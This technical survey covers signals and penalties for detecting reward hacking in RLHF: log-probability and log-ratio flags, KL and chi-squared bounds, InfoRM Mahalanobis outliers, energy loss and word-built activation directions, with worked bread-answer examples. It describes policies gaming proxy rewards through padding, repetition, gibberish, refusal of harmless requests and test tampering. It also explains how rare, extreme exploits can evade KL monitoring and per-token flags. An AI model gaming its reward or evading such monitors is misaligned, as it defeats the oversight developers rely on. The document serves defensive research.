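The log-probability of an answer under the reference model is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. None of these is above zero, so adding tokens can't raise the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, $T$, gives the average log-probability per token. The log-ratio, $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, compares the log-probability of the same answer under the policy and the reference model. Its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

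Suppose the reference model gives each token a 50% chance in two answers, one with 20 tokens and one with 200. Training has raised that chance to 80% per token in the short answer and 52.5% in the long one.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −13.9 | −138.6 |
| Reference log-probability per token | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log-ratio of policy to reference | 9.4 | 9.8 |

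The first measure makes the long answer look ten times as suspect, although none of its tokens is more surprising than the short answer's. A threshold of −100 would flag any answer this long, good or bad. The per-token figure removes the effect of length. The log-ratio largely removes it too, since length lowers both models' probabilities, but small differences between the models still add up over many tokens. A 5% rise in probability at each of 200 tokens makes the whole answer about 17,000 times as probable.

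### What the log-ratio adds to the proxy reward

The log-ratio looks like the natural signal, since it is largest for the answers that training has promoted most. But for a fully trained policy it contains nothing new. For one prompt, the policy chooses probabilities that sum to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Adding a little probability to answer $y$ changes this total at the rate $\hat r(y) - \lambda\big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\big)$. At the maximum the rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving gives

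$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and depends only on the prompt. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach the same form in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and call it an exponential tilting of the original distribution.

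At the optimum, then, the log-ratio is the proxy reward divided by the penalty weight, minus a constant for the prompt. Two answers to one prompt that both earn a proxy reward of 2 have the same log-ratio, even if one has a gold reward of +2 and the other −3. A threshold on the log-ratio is a threshold on proxy reward in different units. (The reference log-probability does not have this problem, because the proxy reward doesn't determine it.)

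Real policies stop short of the optimum. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

Only the last term is new information. Its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the optimal policy, which equals the policy's shortfall on the training objective divided by $\lambda$. For a policy 0.1 points short of the best achievable objective, the average is 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 2 at $\lambda = 0.05$. With a weak penalty, even a nearly optimal policy can therefore have log-ratios that differ considerably from what its rewards imply.

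The last term reflects how training went and may have little to do with quality. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with the same reward for every correct proof. Training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already the most probable and almost never raised that of the least probable ones, whereas the formula would give all correct proofs of a theorem the same log-ratio. The run made one pass through the data with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers, so it was probably far from the optimum.

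### Why improbable answers deserve suspicion

Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behavior they have seen or imagined. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a correlation $r > 0$ with the gold reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less gold reward than the reference policy. In one of the paper's test environments, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal driving, but the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, something human drivers hardly ever make others do.

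The definition allows proxy and gold reward to differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(a - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right],$$

where $a$ is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages its logarithm. An answer with a log-ratio of 3 adds 3 to the KL average and about 19 to the $\chi^2$ average, and one with a log-ratio of 10 adds 10 and about 22,000.

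Suppose that $r = 0.8$, proxy reward is normally distributed over the reference model's answers, and the policy follows the optimum formula. At a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the theorem guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.27. At a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, it allows a gold loss of up to 3.0. The policy may still be better than the reference model, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. The bound also applies only to the policy's average, so it can't identify which answers are bad.

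Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst reward that fits the correlation. They work out that reward exactly and obtain the bound

$$r\,a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}.$$

The subtracted $a^2$ is the part of the policy's movement that proxy reward accounts for linearly. Only the rest can count against the policy in the worst case. In the example above, subtracting it raises the guaranteed gain at a proxy gain of 1 from 0.27 to 0.29 and reduces the possible loss at a proxy gain of 2 from 3.0 to 2.6. They report that policies trained on this worst case had higher worst-case reward than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method across several environments.

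### Visited states and single actions

An agent can reach unusual states through actions that each look ordinary. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin over the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit over time (the occupancy measure). They estimate this divergence with a separate network trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior.

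The table shows median gold reward over five random seeds, each with the best penalty weight found for that method.

| Training | Glucose monitoring (thousands) | Language model (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ over actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| $\chi^2$ over states and actions | −47.6 | same as over actions |
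| Training on gold reward | −43.4 | not run |

In the glucose simulator, penalties on actions prevented disastrous results but failed to beat the reference policy, while the penalty on visited states performed almost as well as training on the gold reward. In the RLHF experiment, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each episode ends after the model writes one answer. The gap between the $\chi^2$ and KL penalties was 0.13, smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across the KL runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the gold reward, which a developer without labels would not have.

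The difference between states and actions matters when flagging AI agents that work over many steps. Each step might be one the reference model would often take, even though the steps together lead to a situation it would almost never reach. A flag that checks steps separately could then miss the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ in RLHF too, as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations and tool use.

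### Distance from the reference model and distance from the data

So far, the reference model has served as a proxy for the reward model's training data. This works if the preference comparisons used the reference model's answers, but developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies what goes wrong in that case for methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

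In Rashidinejad and Tian's example, the initial model is equally likely to give each of three possible answers. The data cover the good answer A well but rarely include the bad answer C. If C's gold reward is one point lower than the other answer's, a labeler will still prefer C about 27% of the time, so a single comparison can easily favor it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with a probability of at least about 10%, DPO and several related methods can then end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any dataset of two or more comparisons. Flagging answers with low reference probability can't help here, because C is as probable as A under the initial model.

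Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure probability under the reward model's training data instead. Their reward model keeps its language-model output alongside the scoring output, and learns to predict the next token of the answers in the preference data while learning to score them. A token with a predicted probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported, and one such token makes the whole answer unsupported. During training, the value estimate for an unsupported token is set to a fixed minimum of −15, while supported tokens keep their ordinary estimates.

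A test of the signal paired each answer from three runs of ordinary reinforcement learning with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. It then measured how often the proxy reward model and a larger gold model preferred the same answer.

| Run | Supported answers | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The reward model was clearly less reliable on unsupported answers, and the share of such answers rose during training. But it still ranked about 60% of the pairs containing them correctly. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs contain unsupported answers, and accuracy matches the averages over the three runs, 60% on those pairs and 74% on the rest. Flagging the pairs with unsupported answers would catch 200 of the 330 errors but also flag 300 of the 670 correct verdicts, a precision of 40%. Precision for exploits alone would be lower,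 because the errors include every ranking mistake, including cases where the reward model underrated a good answer.

Flagging an answer whenever a single token falls below the threshold also brings back some of the length effect. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of falling below it, the rule flags 5% of 50-token answers but 39% of 500-token answers.

The rule did well as a training method. Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and gold reward kept rising where most of the alternatives overoptimized. Their policy could move further from the initial model, measured by KL divergence, than policies under an ordinary KL penalty could before gold reward fell. In a second test, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a person, their policy beat the initial model in 61.5% of comparisons after 158 training steps, against 46.8%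 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and 51.8% for a policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble. They caution that the method assumes a well-trained reward model. If the reward model learns from the preference data to score padding highly, padded answers are supported.

### Exploits that stay probable

Repetition is the simplest exploit that this signal can miss. Once a passage has appeared, a language model tends to assign high probability to repeats of it. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token the first time, starting to repeat it adds a further −7, and nine repetitions average −0.05 per token. The total is −46 over 200 tokens, or −0.23 per token, so the repeated version looks more normal than the single sentence on a per-token average. Repeating the prompt was the typical exploit that Bukharin and colleagues found for the Skywork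 reward model.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a short burst of nonsense. If a fluent 300-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.7 per token, replacing 10 tokens with gibberish at −10 each lowers the average only to −1.0. A signal based on the least probable stretch of text would detect the gibberish, but not the repetition.

KL divergence is an average over answers, so a low value can hide answers with very high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues treat proxy reward as gold reward plus an error, and show that what a KL penalty guarantees depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When the proxy reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed, they prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to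 zero.

The policy in their proof behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the reference model's rewards average zero and exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Each policy in the table below has an average proxy reward about 1.5 points higher than the reference model's.

| How often the policy exploits | Reward of the exploits | KL divergence | Log-ratio of each exploit |
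|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | above 10 | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| 1 answer in 100 | above 100 | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | above 1,000 | 0.013 | 13.8 |

As the exploits become rarer and more extreme, the divergence that a developer monitors approaches zero. If the high rewards come from the error, average gold reward stays at the reference model's level. Flagging single answers would detect the exploits better, because the log-ratio of each exploit grows down the table. However, the answers checked must include an exploit, and a sample of 200 from the last policy has only an 18% chance of doing so. Heavy tails also make the optimum formula fail, because $Z(x)$ becomes infinite.

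Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found none. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, but the evidence was ambiguous for random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that maximized reward. The highest-reward sequence they found was easy to detect, with a reference log-probability of −1,339.7 over at most 133 tokens, or about −10 per token. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

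Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty lets gold reward grow without limit when errors have light tails and are independent of gold reward. But Gao and colleagues measured gold reward peaking and then falling. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and gold reward are not independent, so answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

### Correct answers that look improbable

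He and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A proof earned 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, so the training reward was also the gold standard and left essentially no room for exploits. On such a task, every low-probability flag on a rewarded proof is a false alarm, and precision is zero at any threshold.

Training used about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and testing used 200 others. The measure was pass@$N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. Ordinary training raised pass@$N$ for $N$ up to about 16 but lowered it below the starting model's for large $N$. The model had become better at theorems it could already prove but no longer found some rare proofs of harder ones.

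The rare proofs matter because a user can run the checker on hundreds of attempts. If a model proves a theorem once in 128 attempts on average, the probability that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is 63%. Making the correct proofs 20% more probable raises that to 70%. The same relative improvement makes almost no difference over 128 attempts for a theorem the model already proves half the time.

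He et al. therefore favored low-probability outputs instead of flagging them. Among the correct proofs of a theorem, they gave the least probable the full reward of 1, the most probable about 0.75, and the rest a reward in between.

| Training | Theorems solved during one pass (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

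Both unlikeliness runs also used a KL weight of 0.10 instead of 0.02, but that change alone did not explain the gain. In a control run, the higher weight stopped the decline at large $N$ but did not improve much on the starting model. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the full recipe solved 88.8% of the test theorems within 128 attempts, up from 83.1% for the starting model.

He and colleagues ranked proofs by their probability under the current policy, which is close to the reference model only early in training. Proofs are also an unusually favorable case for rewarding rarity, because the checker rejects improbable nonsense that a learned reward model may accept. The experiment shows that some of the most valuable answers are improbable, but not how often that is true in ordinary conversation.

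### Three rankings of the bread answers

The table below gives invented probabilities for the four answers about dense bread. The log-ratios are calculated for an optimal policy with a penalty weight of 0.5 and proxy rewards that are normally distributed over the reference model's answers, which makes the prompt's constant $\log Z$ equal to 2. The scrambled answer's log-ratio, for example, is 2.3 divided by 0.5, minus 2.

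| Answer | Tokens | Reference log-probability | Per token | Log-ratio at the optimum | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | −60 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Padded | 400 | −240 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Finger-test | 50 | −120 | −2.4 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| Scrambled | 60 | −480 | −8.0 | 2.6 | −3.0 |

The total log-probability ranks both exploits as more suspect than both genuine improvements, so its AUROC is 1.0. The padded answer scores badly only because it is long, so this result is partly luck. A useful, equally fluent 400-token guide would also get −240, and a padded answer of 100 tokens would tie with the plain one.

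Measured per token, the signal makes the same mistakes as ensemble disagreement. A threshold of −2 flags the scrambled answer and the finger-test answer, while the padded answer has the highest per-token probability of the four. The AUROC is 0.5.

The log-ratio also scores 1.0, but only because the two exploits happen to have the highest proxy rewards. Ranking by proxy reward gives the same order. If the reward model had given the finger-test answer a reward of 2.0 instead of 1.6, its log-ratio would have been 2.0 and it would have ranked as more suspect than the padded answer.

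The support test of Dai and colleagues could handle the finger-test answer better. That answer's wording is unusual, but if none of its tokens has a probability below 0.002 under the preference data, it passes the 0.0001 threshold. The padded answer also passes, because the preference data contain many answers like it. The scrambled answer almost certainly fails because it contains a fragment of random text.

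## Outliers in a reward model's internal features

The reference model's probabilities depend on an answer's exact wording, so two answers that give the same advice can have very different probabilities. Before a reward model computes a score, it turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its feature representation, and answers with similar content tend to get similar numbers. The space of all possible lists is the model's latent space, and an outlier is an answer whose list is far from those of the reference model's answers.

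### Distance that allows for normal variation

The simplest measure is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the average reference answer. It ignores how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes both into account:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}.$$

Here $z$ is the answer's list of numbers, $\mu$ is the average list over the reference model's answers, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. With only one feature, $D$ is how many standard deviations $z$ is from $\mu$.

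Suppose a reward model represents answers to baking questions with two features. The first increases with the number of baking terms and the second with the answer's length, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference answers. Longer answers usually contain more baking terms, so suppose the features' correlation is 0.9. For an answer with features $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes $D^2 = (a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)/0.19$.

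| Answer | Baking terms | Length | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Reference answers at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, many terms | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Short, many terms | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1 in 22,000 |

The second answer is closer to the average in straight-line distance but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance, because short reference answers rarely contain many baking terms. The last column is calculated assuming that the features are normally distributed. In that case, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. For two features, the share of reference answers beyond $D$, called the p-value, is $e^{-D^2/2}$.

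### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model's features contain a great deal that has nothing to do with preference, so an answer can be far out for reasons that don't matter. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the training so that the features keep as little as possible beyond what predicts the labelers' choices. This is the information bottleneck principle. With $X$ for the pair of answers, $S$ for the features and $Y$ for the labeler's choice, training maximizes

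$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards features that predict the choice, and the second charges for everything else the features contain about the text. Neither can be computed directly for text, so the team maximized a lower bound:

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) - \beta \sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

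The language model outputs a mean $m$ and a spread $v$ for each of 128 features, and the training code draws each feature's value at random from the distribution they define. A small network then turns the 128 values into a reward. The KL term gives each feature a penalty of $\tfrac12(m^2+v^2-1-\ln v^2)$. A feature with mean 0 and spread 1 for every answer is pure noise and has no penalty. A feature that places an answer precisely at 2, with a spread of 0.1, has a penalty of 3.8. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that the team recommends, this penalty lowers the objective by 0.38, more than half of the 0.69 loss from a coin-flip guess on a pair. Training should keep such a feature only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.38.

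However, the bottleneck removes only information that does not help predict the labels. If labelers tended to choose longer answers, length does help predict them, and the objective does not push the model to discard it. In practice the method does reduce length bias, since policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM was also 1 to 4 points more accurate on RewardBench across four language models, and about equally accurate on held-out data similar to its training data.

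The 2024 experiments included a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A policy trained against the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy overoptimized late in training. With an InfoRM proxy of the same size, proxy and gold reward both kept rising, even when the team deliberately flipped 25% of the labels. This is evidence that InfoRM is a better reward model, but it doesn't test a method for flagging single answers.

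### From outliers to a flag

Miao and colleagues also noticed that overoptimized policies produced many outliers in InfoRM's latent space, and they built an index of how far a policy's answers as a group had drifted. In the longer version of the work, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced that index with a test of each answer:

1. Pass the reference model's answers and the policy's answers through InfoRM and record the features.
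2. Compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the reference answers, and the squared distance $D_i^2$ of each policy answer.
3. Convert the distance to a p-value, $p_i = 1 - F_{\chi^2_d}(D_i^2)$, where $F_{\chi^2_d}$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, one per feature.
4. Flag the answer if $p_i < 0.01$.

The Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers that are flagged. If the reference answers were normally distributed, about 1% of them would be flagged, so a MOP near 1% means the policy's answers look like the reference model's.

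With two features, the 0.01 threshold is a distance of 3.0. With 128 it is about 13.0, and a typical reference answer is already at 11.3, because small deviations add up over many features. An answer that is typical in 127 features would have to be about 6.4 standard deviations out in the last one to get a flag. With two features, 2.9 standard deviations would be enough. Conversely, an answer that deviates 15% more than usual in every feature gets a flag although no single feature looks odd. The test is therefore better at finding answers that are slightly strange all over than answers with one glaring fault. (The team also applies a mapping that preserves local structure before the test, which may change the number of dimensions.)

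Miao and colleagues ran the test on policies based on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from 15 datasets covering general instructions, safety, factual questions and other tasks. In every setting, answers that GPT-4 labeled as exploits lay far outside the cluster of reference answers, and the policy's other answers stayed inside it. During training against a standard reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply. On Llama2-7B, straight-line distance did not separate the exploits from the other answers, and cosine distance was close to zero for all of them.

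The signal depended on the bottleneck. In a standard reward model's latent space, the answers were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably mark exploits. Miao and colleagues conclude that the flag works only with InfoRM, so a developer who wants it must retrain a reward model on the original comparisons, though this takes no new labels. They compared two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, which preserves which answers are neighbors but not how far apart distant answers are, so their evidence is weaker than a comparison of distances would be. InfoRM doesn't have to supply the training reward, since the team used it to monitor policies trained against other reward models.

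MOP was also useful for deciding when to stop training. On Llama2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, stopping when MOP rose gave a much better policy than finishing the run against the standard reward model, and a better one than training with a KL penalty. However, any trigger that fires before quality declines would help in such a run, so this result supports the timing of the alarm but not its accuracy on single answers.

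### How much the flag proves

Like the 1.96 threshold for ensemble disagreement, the 0.01 threshold fixes the alarm rate on reference answers but not on genuine improvements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 policy answers are exploits and the flag catches all of them. If it also marks 1% of the other 900, precision is 92%, but if it marks 10%, precision falls to 53%. MOP would be about 11% in the first case and 19% in the second, and a developer without labels could not tell how much of it came from exploits.

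Even the 1% alarm rate is uncertain. The chi-squared test needs normally distributed reference features, and the team gets approximate normality by discarding reference answers that lie too far from the center. If 5% of the reference model's answers contain code and form a small cluster, the filter may remove them. The test would then treat every such answer as an outlier and flag about 6% of the reference model's own answers. A policy that learned to use code in the 20% of its answers where it helps would have a MOP of about 21%, even if it never exploited the reward model.

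The 2025 experiments had no gold score, so Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label exploits. It checked each answer for severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request, and content that strays far from the question, then answered yes, no or invalid. These are common exploits, but flattery or an invented fact in a fluent answer would pass as normal. The labels also ignore whether an answer earned a high proxy reward or was better than the reference model's, and many "normal" answers are no improvement. The clean separation in the plots therefore shows that answers with the three known faults are outliers, but not where unknown exploits lie.

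The main text and appendices present the detection experiments only as plots, with no precision, recall, AUROC or false positive rate. The closest figure comes from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another paper by the same group, in which two expert annotators checked 200 cases from each of two tasks.

| Task | Source of the exploit labels | Agreement with the annotators |
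|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | GPT-4 with a list of known patterns | 97.5% |
| Summaries | InfoRM outliers | 95% |

The second row is the only human check of the InfoRM flag in the two 2025 papers, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 summaries were exploits. If ten were, a detector that never flagged anything would also have agreed with the annotators 95% of the time. If 100 were, the ten disagreements would mean a false positive rate of at most 10%. The first row shows that GPT-4 applies the list much as people do. But the annotators worked from descriptions of the same faults, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that the list is complete.

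### Turning the distance into a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward. Their information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularization trains the policy on

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y),$$

with a best value of 0.1 for $\gamma$. This uses no threshold, so every answer pays according to its distance. A KL penalty makes a policy pay for unfamiliar wording, while IBL lets it use new words at no cost as long as the features stay near those of the reference answers.

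GPT-4 compared policies trained with IBL to policies trained on the same InfoRM reward with either no penalty or a KL penalty. Each cell gives IBL's win percentage, then its loss percentage. The rest were ties.

| Base model | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
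| Llama3-8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 |

IBL helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM policies still showed some exploitation late in training. On the helpfulness prompts, where the team saw no explicit exploitation with InfoRM, its advantage over no penalty was mostly small. Another test lowered the risk of exploits by training on twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts. There, IBL beat the unpenalized policy by only 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness. These results are consistent with a penalty that removes exploits where they occur and does little elsewhere. They don't show how many good answers the penalty discouraged, because a win rate combines the answers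 it improved with those it made worse.

Miao and colleagues also prove that IBL is equivalent to optimizing the worst reward consistent with the preference data. The proof links Mahalanobis distance to the uncertainty of the Bayesian linear head, which grows in directions that the training comparisons did not cover. If the compared answers come independently from the reference model and the features average zero, the matrix of their feature differences is about twice the reference model's covariance matrix. The distance and the uncertainty then differ only by a constant factor.

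The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but InfoRM computes it with a small network. The experiments don't match the proof's assumption about the data either, because the reward models were trained on Anthropic's published comparisons and the reference models on ShareGPT, a different dataset of chatbot conversations. The distance can therefore miss the same errors that low reference probability misses when the comparisons come from other models.

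### Energy loss in the policy

The same group also found a signal inside the policy itself. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers (a hidden state) into another. Miao and colleagues call the sum of the absolute values in a hidden state its energy, and define the energy loss of layer $\ell$ as

$$\Delta E_\ell = \lVert h_\ell^{\text{in}}\rVert_1 - \lVert h_\ell^{\text{out}}\rVert_1.$$

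If a layer receives (3, −2, 1) and outputs (2, −1, 1), the energies are 6 and 4 and the energy loss is 2. The energy loss of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. "Energy" here means size, and "loss" means the drop from input to output, not a training loss.

In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and on summarization, the energy loss of the final layer rose steadily during reinforcement learning. Answers labeled as exploits had higher energy losses than the policy's other answers. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns. The group's explanation is that the policy overfits to patterns the reward model likes and pays less attention to the question. They measured attention to the question by how much better the model predicts an answer when it sees the prompt,

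$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. An answer with a perplexity of 20 alone and 5 after the question scores 0.75, while a stock refusal that would fit any question scores near 0. Answers with very high energy losses had low scores.

To explain this pattern, the team offers a theorem. It bounds the mutual information between a model's input $X$ and output $Y$:

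$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(\Delta E_\ell + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \mathbb E\lVert h_\ell^{\text{out}}\rVert_1 - \mathbb E\lVert h_\ell^{\text{in}}\rVert_1.$$

The theorem gives the signal little support. Since $\alpha_\ell$ is minus the average energy loss, the expectation is the variance of the energy loss, so the bound would not change if every answer's energy loss rose by the same amount. For a single answer, more energy loss tightens the bound only while the loss is below average, and the exploits have above-average loss. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect above the average is an open question.

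The theorem also fails as stated. A layer that only reorders the numbers in each hidden state always has an energy loss of 0, so the right-hand side is negative for any $\sigma$ below about 0.4. But mutual information is never negative, and reordering destroys no information. If the theorem is read as requiring only that some large enough $\sigma$ works, it is true of every model and explains nothing. The error is in a proof step that assumes a probability density cannot exceed 1.

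The measurements don't depend on the theorem, but they also have limits. The dialogue labels came from GPT-4 and the same kind of list. GPT-4 could not identify exploits precisely in summaries, so the team used InfoRM outliers as the labels there, and the result shows only that two internal signals agree. The team describes exploits as having an "excessive" increase in energy loss but sets no threshold for flagging them, so a false positive rate can't be measured.

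The tested penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the absolute difference between the policy's and the reference model's energy losses on the same prompt, so it treats increases and decreases equally. With Llama3-8B, two annotators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a KL penalty by 49% to 19% on general instructions and 51% to 20% on summaries.

### Directions built from words

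A newer method reads a model's activations without any labeled examples. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) start with a short list of words for a concept and another for its opposite, such as words of doubt and words of certainty. They use unlabeled prompts to estimate how a small change in the hidden state at a middle layer changes the final layer, on average. They then run this estimate backward to turn each word into a direction in the middle layer. They average the directions for each list and subtract the opposite's average from the concept's. A token's hidden state scores high if it points along the resulting direction.

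The main experiments are about uncertainty. Braun and colleagues combined the scores for four kinds of doubt with the entropy of the model's token predictions. The combination outperformed established confidence estimates across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Pushing the hidden state along the directions made the models hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions affect behavior and don't just correlate with it.

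The same method works with any pair of word lists, and Braun and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it can detect reward hacking. It may suit cases where a model represents what it is doing as a trick, such as an agent that tampers with a test. Exploits of a learned reward model may not involve any such concept. A policy that learned to write long lists because they scored well need not represent them as cheating, and if it doesn't, the method would miss the exploit.

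### The bread answers in two features

The invented two-feature reward model from the start of this section can score the four answers about dense bread. A p-value below 0.01 requires a Mahalanobis distance above 3.0.

| Answer | Baking terms | Length | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Flag | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | no | +0.7 |
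| Padded | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | no | −0.6 |
| Finger-test | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | yes | +1.8 |
| Scrambled | 3.5 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 8.9 | yes | −3.0 |

The flag catches the scrambled answer, which packs many baking terms into 60 tokens. It also wrongly flags the finger-test answer, which has the same combination to a lesser degree because it gives precise instructions in very few words. The flag misses the padded answer because it is long and full of baking terms, as long reference answers usually are. As with ensemble disagreement, one of the two flags is wrong and one of the two exploits is missed. The ranking is slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75, because the padded answer is more of an outlier than the plain one.

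Straight-line distance happens to rank both exploits above both good answers, but only because the padded answer is so long, as with total log-probability.

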